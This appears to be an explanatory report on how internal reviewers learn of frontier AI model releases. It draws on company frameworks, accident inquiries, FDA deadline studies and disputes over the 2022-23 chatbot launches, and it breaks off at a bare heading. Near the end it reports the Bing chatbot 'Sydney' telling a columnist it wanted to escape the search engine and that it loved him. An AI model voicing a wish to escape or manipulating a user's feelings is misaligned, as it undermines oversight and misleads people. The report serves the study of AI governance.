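# How information about imminent AI model releases reaches internal safety reviewers

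## How a release is decided and how reviewers hear of it

Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time, employ people to look for dangers in a model before customers get it. Evaluation staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Security staff protect it from theft and tampering. Senior advisers weigh the results and make a recommendation to the executives, who decide whether to release it. Many large developers set out this work in a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing for severe risks and deciding whether to proceed.

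Such a review can fail even with able reviewers and sensible rules. The reviewers may hear of the release too late to prepare. They may test a version that differs from the one customers will use, or see the results the evening before the decision, too late to work out what they mean. The company can still truthfully report that it tested the model. The harms at issue are large. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

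### From training run to release

A model begins with a training run, which can last for months. Research staff save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and pick promising ones as candidates for release. They then train a candidate further so that it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses dangerous requests. Each round of this training produces a new checkpoint with slightly different abilities. Meanwhile, safeguards staff build protections around the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. The model named in the launch plan keeps changing for much of this period, so a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint that was tested.

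A company's own staff usually start using a model for real work before customers have access to it, a step called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research and external release. Earlier guidance from the UK Government tied testing to decisions about training and securing a model as well as deploying it, since new risks can appear during development. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, was also describing such risks by October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Some companies had by then placed a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a requirement even earlier in the process. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before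 continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. One model may therefore face several decisions, each with its own date.

Meanwhile, product leads choose the launch date, the features and the first customers, and they book computing capacity, publicity and sales staff around that date. Every booking makes a delay more expensive, so it matters a good deal whether the plan includes reviewers from the start or only near the end.

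On paper, OpenAI's severe-risk review follows a fairly clear order. Evaluation staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. "High" means a level of ability that would significantly increase an existing route to severe harm. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from across the company. The group can find that the model is below the threshold, ask for deeper tests, recommend release, or recommend more safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

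The roles differ somewhat under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, hear of the decision promptly afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. Because Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release, the most direct control on a particular model is the officer's approval of its deployment.

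The review process starts only after someone recognises that a planned release needs a review. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Someone has to run a test to discover such an increase. The Safety Advisory Group rules on ambiguous cases, but only those that someone brings to it.

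### How the news travels

Reviewers in a software company can hear of a launch through several channels, and they learn different things from each. A launch calendar is a shared list of planned releases with dates and owners. It gives the earliest warning if product leads add new projects promptly, update dates that change, and let reviewers see confidential entries. A review ticket is a formal request that the product lead opens in a tracking system. It leaves a dated record and names a responsible person. But the lead opens it only after deciding that the launch needs review, and has some reason to wait because a review may delay the launch.

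Reviewers learn less from an access grant, which is permission to use a particular checkpoint. An evaluation engineer who finds a new model on the list of available models knows that it exists, but not when the company wants to release it or whether customers will get this checkpoint or a later one. Reviewers can ask such questions in standing meetings, though a weekly meeting is slow when the whole test may last a week. Word of mouth is often faster than any of these, but it depends on who happens to talk to whom, leaves no record, and gives a reviewer little standing to demand a checkpoint.

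Secrecy narrows all of these channels, for good reason. A leaked launch plan helps competitors, and stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would give a thief the model itself. OpenAI therefore limits access to models by job function and need to know, and sometimes requires extra approvals. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's 2026 account of how it meets Californian and European rules, only authorised personnel may use unreleased models, and the company may log each grant of access. These controls can hinder a review if reviewers have to request access instead of being on the access list from the start. Any logs can also show afterwards on which day the reviewers got the model.

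Both companies describe in some detail who receives the reports at the end of a review, but neither framework specifies how testers first learn of a planned release. Internal procedures may well cover this, though outsiders cannot check them.

### Three intervals

People who disagree about whether reviewers had "enough time" often mean different periods. Four dates are enough to tell these periods apart: the day reviewers learn of the planned release, the day they get access to the model, the day their results are due, and the day of the release decision. Advance notice runs from the day reviewers learn of the release to the decision. The testing window runs from access to the due date. Interpretation time runs from the day the results are ready (the due date, if all goes well) to the decision.

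In an invented example, a product lead tells the reviewers about a release 14 days before the decision. The reviewers get access 9 days before the decision, and their results are due 2 days before it.

| Interval | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 14 − 0 | 14 days |
| Testing window | 9 − 2 | 7 days |
| Interpretation time | 2 − 0 | 2 days |

The intervals overlap, so adding them up would count some days more than once. The 14 days of notice consist of 5 days of waiting for access, 7 of testing and 2 of interpretation. Reviewers can use the waiting days to book outside experts and reserve computing power, but they cannot test the model until they have access. A company spokesman could call this case a two-week review and a tester could call it one week of testing, and both would be right. When journalists reported in 2025 that testing had shrunk from months to days,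 they were counting the testing window.

Small schedule changes do the most damage just before the decision. If the results arrive one day late, the time to interpret them halves. If executives bring the decision forward by two days without moving the due date for results, no interpretation time is left. And if the researchers swap in a new checkpoint four days before the decision, reviewers have two days to test the version customers will get, regardless of how much they tested the old one.

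Review time is counted only up to the release decision, rather than the public launch, because a finding that arrives between the two has to overturn a choice executives have already made. OpenAI's two frameworks set no minimum for any of the three intervals. Anthropic sets deadlines for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who receive a report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it and have 30 days to comment. But executives have already approved the report by then, so the 30 days do not guarantee anyone time to review before a release.

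### Why the tests take time

Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test does not understate its abilities. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. OpenAI therefore tests with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds. That version may have to be trained separately. Even then, the company treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users will later get the model to do.

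Haste affects elicitation first. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted to finishing a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers sample many answers and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. The review is the company's account of its own shortcomings and concerns a regular testing schedule rather than a launch, but in it Anthropic admits fairly directly that a few days can change the quality of a result.

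Repeat runs add to the testing time, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand. If the runs are independent, a tester who makes 300 of them has a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 300). The tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More computers can shorten the wait, but a person still has to read the unusual transcripts and decide whether the model misbehaved or the test was broken.

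Other questions can only be tested with people. OpenAI's "deep dives" may include laboratory studies in biology, assessments by outside organisations, and red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. Specialists in biological weapons are few and have other jobs, and a company that doesn't know its launch date until late will book them late.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that established standards treat risk evaluation as a loop in which developers who add a safeguard must assess the risk again, and repeat this until the risk is acceptable or they halt the release. Anyone who schedules time for only one assessment is implicitly assuming that it will find nothing that needs fixing.

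Automation helps with much of this. OpenAI's "scalable evaluations" are automated tests with scores fixed in advance that indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold. The company adopted them because it now releases models more often. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. Machines can run the tests, mark many of the answers and compare a checkpoint with its predecessor overnight. Automation is less help with dangers that nobody has written a test for, or with evidence that accumulates only through ordinary use. For example, the methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) include monitoring during internal deployment, and staff have to work with the model for a while before there is much to monitor.

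A company can also reduce the testing time it needs by taking precautions before it has proof that they are necessary. OpenAI has applied safety margins and treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Many safeguards also carry over from one release to the next, so a modest update may need only a short review. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that every short testing window is reckless, but it applies to known dangers with existing safeguards, and someone must still check that those safeguards work on the new model. Such caution is also far from an established practice. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margins that European guidance calls for, which are meant partly to cover tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities.

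### Notice, access and authority

Advance notice helps reviewers only if they also have access to the model and some authority to affect the outcome. A company can grant any of these without the others. A security lead may know the launch date for a month but never get to try the model. An evaluation engineer may have the right checkpoint for weeks but mistake it for another research experiment, so nobody calls in the biologists.

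Authority is the power to make a release wait. It can come from a review gate, which a model may not pass until a named review is complete, or from a rule that certain findings are launch-blocking, meaning that they stop the release until someone resolves them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less authority than this. It makes recommendations, but under the framework leadership can decide without its participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". One argument for this arrangement is that a committee that could hold up a product by failing to finish its work would have a veto that nobody had granted it. Another is that a single executive is easier to hold responsible than a group. The drawback is that when the group gets late notice, it can gain more time only by persuading the same leadership that wants to launch.

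According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, the board's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But directors do not run tests, and they depend on management to tell them that a release is coming and what the testers found. The committee can demand reports from leadership, but only if it learns of the release early enough to do so.

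## What older industries learned about safety review against a deadline

Engineers, aviation regulators and drug reviewers worked to fixed deadlines long before AI safety reviewers did, and how they fared is much better documented. After a space shuttle or an airliner crashes, investigators can read the memos and question the people who attended the meetings. Outsiders have rarely had that kind of access to an AI launch. Accident inquiries are biased because they examine only the reviews that went wrong. Research on drug approval partly corrects for this by comparing hundreds of decisions, most of which turned out well.

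### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned in the hours before the launch that cold weather was a danger to the O-rings.

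The engineers raised the matter late because they got the forecast late. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald of Thiokol recalls a phone call telling him that the temperature might drop to 18°F (−8°C) by morning. NASA and Thiokol arranged an emergency teleconference for that evening, giving the engineers a few hours to prepare their charts. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers soon found a weak point in the argument, because gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C) and the damage therefore did not seem to depend on temperature. Thiokol's managers left the line to confer, overruled their engineers, and came back recommending launch.

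In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly, and NASA challenged its case. On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers instead challenged Thiokol's case for waiting. Thiokol engineers later told the presidential commission on the accident that they had felt they had to prove the launch unsafe. They had good reason to worry but not enough data to prove it, and a few more hours would hardly have changed that. When the person asking for a delay bears the burden of proof, missing evidence counts in favour of going ahead. Late notice makes this worse because reviewers have less time to gather evidence.

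After some ten years of work on the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) that the managers believed the launch was acceptably safe. She rejects the common account that they knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule. In her view, managers and engineers had been teaching themselves for years to believe the risk was acceptable. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to think the joint would still hold, and certified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle then came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and the next damage looked less alarming because something like it had happened before. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule, because the people involved kept revising what counted as normal.

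She also explains why nobody higher up stopped the drift. An organisation's division of labour, rules and reporting habits can keep people from knowing or understanding a risk even when nobody is trying to hide it, which she calls structural secrecy. Specialists at Thiokol and NASA wrote long analyses of the seals, but senior officials saw short summaries that described the problem as under control. The same thing happened on the evening before the launch. The managers on the teleconference did not tell the officials with final authority that it had taken place, because they understood the rules to mean that a dispute the contractor had settled at their level did not have to go any higher.

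If Vaughan is right that the managers were following procedure in good faith rather than being reckless, replacing them might not have helped, because their successors could make the same mistakes by following the same procedure. Schedule pressure still matters in her explanation, but as part of a "culture of production" in which people at every level took for granted that meeting dates was part of doing the job well.

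### The pictures NASA never took of Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in ways Vaughan found familiar. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home 16 days later, killing another seven astronauts. For most of the flight, engineers on the ground knew about the strike but not how bad the damage was.

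Bob Page, who chaired the group that examined launch film, asked the manager Wayne Hale whether the military could photograph the shuttle Columbia's wing in orbit. Hale held a top-secret clearance and knew how to make such a request. According to the investigators' text as published by Spaceflight Now, this was the first of three separate requests for images, and there were at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. One later request came from the team assessing the debris strike, but its engineer sent it through his own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Hale's inquiry reached the Defense Department, which had begun to act on it when the chair of the mission management team called it off. She had asked other managers, but not the debris team, whether anyone needed the pictures, and had found no formal requirement for them.

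The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof as their predecessors at Thiokol. To get pictures of the damage, they had to show that it endangered the flight, but they needed the pictures to find that out. An AI tester could be in a similar position if executives agree to more testing time only after someone has found a serious problem.

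CAIB also traced the schedule pressure to a particular date. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. Foam had already struck part of a booster on a flight in October 2002. NASA managers asked for an analysis but set the due date after the next launch, then let it slip past Columbia's planned landing, so the shuttles kept flying while the analysis was unfinished. Listing a review on the launch calendar does little good if the launch can go ahead before the review is finished.

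The board listed "schedule pressures" as one of several organisational causes of the accident, along with years of tight budgets and shifting priorities. In its view, investigators who look only at the technical fault and the person who made the mistake will fix the part, retrain the person, and wrongly believe they have solved the problem.

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its description

At NASA, most of the people with the information were inside the agency. The Boeing 737 MAX was reviewed by an outside regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the aircraft in 2017. Two of the jets crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

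Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and allowed it to move the horizontal tail much further. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing made these changes during certification and communicated them poorly. Some FAA staff were therefore assessing the earlier, milder version. In a later review, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues including the software's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and the amount of control it had over the tail.

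The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how this had happened. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), different FAA groups had heard different things about MCAS at different times, and none had all the information. The panel thought technical staff would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had known the full details. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarises the panel's criticism that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of what the software did and only "limited involvement" in overseeing it.

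The problem went beyond poor coordination in at least one respect. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training standards about MCAS's extension to low speeds. The group left MCAS out of its report, so airline pilots learned nothing about it from their manuals. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud.

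This accident is perhaps the closest of the three to an AI tester's situation, because software is easy to change after review. An early briefing can do harm if it leaves reviewers confident that they know the system. Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS years before the aircraft entered service, so a record of advance notice would have looked excellent. The FAA staff needed a new notice each time the design changed in a way that affected their assessment, and someone responsible for sending it to all the groups concerned. At an AI company, the equivalent change is a new checkpoint, a more capable set of tools, or a plan to offer the model to many more users.

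### Drug approvals just before the deadline

We can't learn from accident reports how often a deadline makes a review worse, but drug approval offers some numbers. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide at least 90% of applications within a set time. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first, then ten after 1997. The FDA can miss individual deadlines, but it could lose much of the fee income if it missed too many.

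Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn used these dates in a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it was later withdrawn or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. They reported such problems in 14% of the drugs approved just before the deadline and 3% of the others.

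The FDA disputed this at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA staff could not reproduce the figures, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare them with. Janet Woodcock, another senior FDA official, said the deadlines were guidelines that managers had permission to miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

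Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted that the team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The near-deadline rate was now three times the other rate instead of nearly five times. The percentages come to about 13 and 11 drugs, which is why a handful of missed warnings could change the result so much. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data count as near-deadline approvals, so Carpenter and Throckmorton apparently classified the drugs differently.

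In a later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first looked at 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and found that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Once the six-month deadline was in place, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before the 1992 law, the chance of approval had no such peak in the sixth month.

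They then tracked 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, the year, its priority status, and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The standard errors imply wide 95% ranges for these ratios, roughly 1.2 to 9 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. Drugs approved just before a deadline also received more safety alerts, but the difference in discontinued dosage forms could easily have been due to chance.

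Difficult drugs take longest to review and may therefore pile up near the deadline, in which case the drugs would explain the results, not the rush. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones, though they accept that no study of this kind can rule out a hidden difference. Their case is also helped by the comparison group, which contains drugs approved after the deadline and so should include many of the hardest applications.

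Their explanation is that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the label, including doses and warnings, and consults outside experts on difficult drugs. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they had to "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. It is less certain that near-deadline drugs in particular were less likely to get a committee review, since that difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. If this explanation is right, a review can suffer because reviewers have too little time to interpret the evidence, even when they have collected all of it.

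Later research has not settled the dispute. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not help predict a withdrawal or a boxed warning. The research team included the FDA economist who had answered Carpenter in 2008. The sample contained 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with later warnings, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. With so few events, the failure to find a link is weak evidence that there is none. In the same year, Nicholas Downing and colleagues did find a link among 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, using a broader definition of a safety event that included FDA safety communications. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study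 Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that there were 123 such events over a median of 11.7 years, affecting 32% of the products.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadlines that no law imposed, using drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved far more drugs in December than in any other month, and more at the end of a month than at the start. American reviewers also sped up before Thanksgiving, and Asian reviewers before the Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, although the American estimate was only marginally significant. The link was stronger in years when regulators had left more approvals until December.

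Cohen and colleagues checked two innocent explanations. December's drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they worked, and companies did not seem to time their applications for when reviewers would be tired at Christmas. The most likely remaining explanation is that people hurry to finish pending work. A deadline can apparently affect a review even when there is no formal penalty for missing it. This matters for AI companies, where executives usually choose the launch date themselves.

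The FDA's deadlines helped to reduce average review times from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which benefited patients who needed the drugs. Carpenter and Cohen both say that these gains may outweigh the harm. On balance, the evidence favours a real deadline effect, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Responsible-AI staff and the launch date

Drug reviewers are government officials, but the best early evidence on staff who review products inside technology companies comes from interviews, mostly with people who worked on fairness and other social harms of AI rather than on catastrophic risks. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. They found participants partly through recommendations from earlier ones, and chose people whose work directly affected products. Most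 of the interviews took place in late 2019 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were doing this work as volunteers alongside their official jobs, and 14 were doing it alone. Most described organisations that acted only after bad publicity or legal pressure. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already headed for release. News spread through personal relationships, and nobody was quite sure whose job it was to deal with problems. Short development schedules pushed staff towards goals they could measure quickly. Asked what would work better, most wanted a mandatory review before new features were released. Participants in a separate workshop went further, recommending that people at several levels of a company have veto power and that nobody be able to override a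 decision to stop.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at launches in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, 21 connected with responsible-AI work and four from ordinary machine learning, and observed about 40 hours of talks and other events in 2022. Product managers controlled the time and money for a review, and they resisted most when a recommendation would delay a launch. They seldom did so out of hostility. One interviewee remembered friendly colleagues who told her they had to get to launch.

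Teams often consulted the ethics staff after they had trained a model and shortly before they deployed it. By then they could only scramble to make changes or delay the release. Interviewees had much better experiences when teams came to them while still working out the idea, because a suggestion could change the design without making anyone miss a deadline. One interviewee wondered why teams kept coming so late. Part of the reason may be that nothing required them to come sooner. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that a small team could not possibly audit every product.

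An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention also bore the burden of proof. He had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships through which staff heard about new products. The intern had three bosses in three months.

Both research teams relied on volunteers who spoke anonymously, and neither could check their accounts against company records. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or the most frightened may have kept quiet, so we cannot use the interviews to estimate how common late consultation was. They are better evidence of how it happens, especially since the two teams heard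 similar things several years apart. The frontier developers have since written detailed safety frameworks, and few of the interviewees had that kind of support.

### Regulators who decide and colleagues who advise

These industries differ most from an AI company in what happens when reviewers run out of time. A company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, even though delay has drawbacks. At an AI company, a launch usually goes ahead if an internal adviser says nothing, unless there is a review gate. OpenAI's rules, for example, let leadership decide without its Safety Advisory Group. Late notice is therefore a bigger problem for an in-house reviewer than for a regulator, who can at least refuse to hurry.

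Boeing's arrangement was somewhere between the two, since some of its own employees had authority from the FAA to approve design changes on the agency's behalf. The JATR panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them, according to Insurance Journal (2019). A company could give its safety staff formal power to block releases and still have this problem, because the executives who want the launch also decide the staff's pay and promotion. CAIB recommended that NASA create a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. An AI company could set up a similar authority without a law requiring it.

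The drug figures are harder to apply to AI. Drug companies usually spend five to ten years on human trials before they apply for approval, so FDA reviewers start with completed evidence and have months to read it. AI testers have to produce much of their evidence during the review itself, sometimes within days, as in the one-week test of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. Shortening such a brief review probably does more damage, but nobody has measured it.

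An AI release may need less caution than a shuttle launch, since a company can repeat most of its tests cheaply and withdraw the model afterwards. But Challenger is a warning against giving a model a shorter review merely because it resembles its predecessor. NASA's engineers were reassured by earlier flights that had returned safely, though they had never properly tested how one of the shuttle's joints behaved in severe cold.

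A study like Carpenter's would be very hard to do on AI models now. The FDA keeps dated records of drug applications, approvals, warnings and withdrawals, yet Carpenter's estimate for withdrawals was still very imprecise. There are far fewer frontier models than approved drugs. AI companies also seldom publish when their reviewers got access, and they have no common register of the harm that followed release.

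## 2022 and 2023: chatbot launches and the reviewers who were bypassed or overruled

Outsiders know how AI companies reviewed the launches of 2022 and 2023 mainly through former directors and employees, leaked messages and court testimony. The testimony comes from a 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers used the words of several former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

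These witnesses spoke under oath, so their accounts carry more weight than remarks on a podcast. But Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that would damage Altman, and Musk ran a competing AI company. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Its verdict concerned Musk's claims about the nonprofit, so it does not settle whether any model skipped a safety review.

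### How OpenAI's directors heard of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled the company, said in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told the podcast *The TED AI Show*, according to Fortune (2024). She also said that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company, and sometimes lied to them outright. In May 2026 a jury watched a video deposition in which she repeated the story about ChatGPT under oath. She testified that by then she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reported.

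Toner knows first-hand what she heard as a director and when. Her phrase "the board" must refer to the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also directors. Her account does not cover the company's testers, who may well have known about the launch for weeks.

OpenAI's answer is that the model behind ChatGPT, from the GPT-3.5 series, was already public. Software developers could already use it in their own products, and the launch mostly added a free chat window. This is a fair reply to the claim that a dangerous new model escaped review, but it does not contradict Toner, whose complaint is about notice. A familiar model can also become riskier when many more people use it. After the launch, researchers in various fields tried to get dangerous information out of the chatbot and posted their results, according to the Bulletin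 of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

Earlier notice might not have changed the launch. But the directors' job was to oversee the company on behalf of its mission, and they depended on its managers to tell them what it was doing. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in her own deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

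### Microsoft's test in India

The next dispute involves a different body with a similar name, the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of Microsoft and OpenAI staff that reviews models before they go to customers. Microsoft describes it as a "comprehensive pre-release review process" and says the two companies established its procedures in 2021. Models that reach certain capability thresholds need a review before their first release and another before "downstream deployment", which would include Microsoft putting an OpenAI model into one of its own products. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through this process.

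Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, said the safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, he gave the example of a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft began quietly testing it in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

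Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, telling the newspaper that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft later changed its account and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Kokotajlo, who was repeating what others had told him, was therefore right about the model.

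The denial may have been an honest mistake. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson had told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". If Microsoft replaced the model partway through this test, many employees could have known about the test without knowing about the change. This would also help to explain how the test got past the safety board, since changing the model in an existing test is not a product launch. However, no direct evidence supports this explanation.

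The users in India noticed that something was wrong, and one complained about the chatbot on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, according to Fortune (2023). Bing's chatbot became notorious only in February 2023, when it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him. Semafor quotes a Microsoft manager who wrote that month that people in several markets had used Sydney for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later admitted that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Limited tests are meant partly to collect such warnings before a wider release, but these warnings do not seem to have reached the people who needed them.

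It is harder to establish who at OpenAI knew about the test. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified in 2026 that GPT-4 had run in Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Madhyamam, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. It also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. McCauley heard of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central gives a similar account of the meeting and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel denied the allegations.

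These details are hard to reconcile. Someone at OpenAI must have known that Microsoft was considering the test if the company advised against it, but Altman can hardly be blamed for not mentioning the test at a meeting if OpenAI's leaders did not know it had started. Perhaps OpenAI's staff objected to the plan and did not hear that Microsoft had gone ahead, or perhaps Altman knew and said nothing, as some directors evidently suspected. TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss him in November 2023, though he returned within days.

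OpenAI certainly knew about the public release of the new Bing in February 2023. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to its search engine. Microsoft released it anyway. On Shaw's account, reviewers had approved this release. The Indian test was different, because the committee responsible for approving it apparently never got the chance to consider it.

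### Disputes over what the safety board had approved

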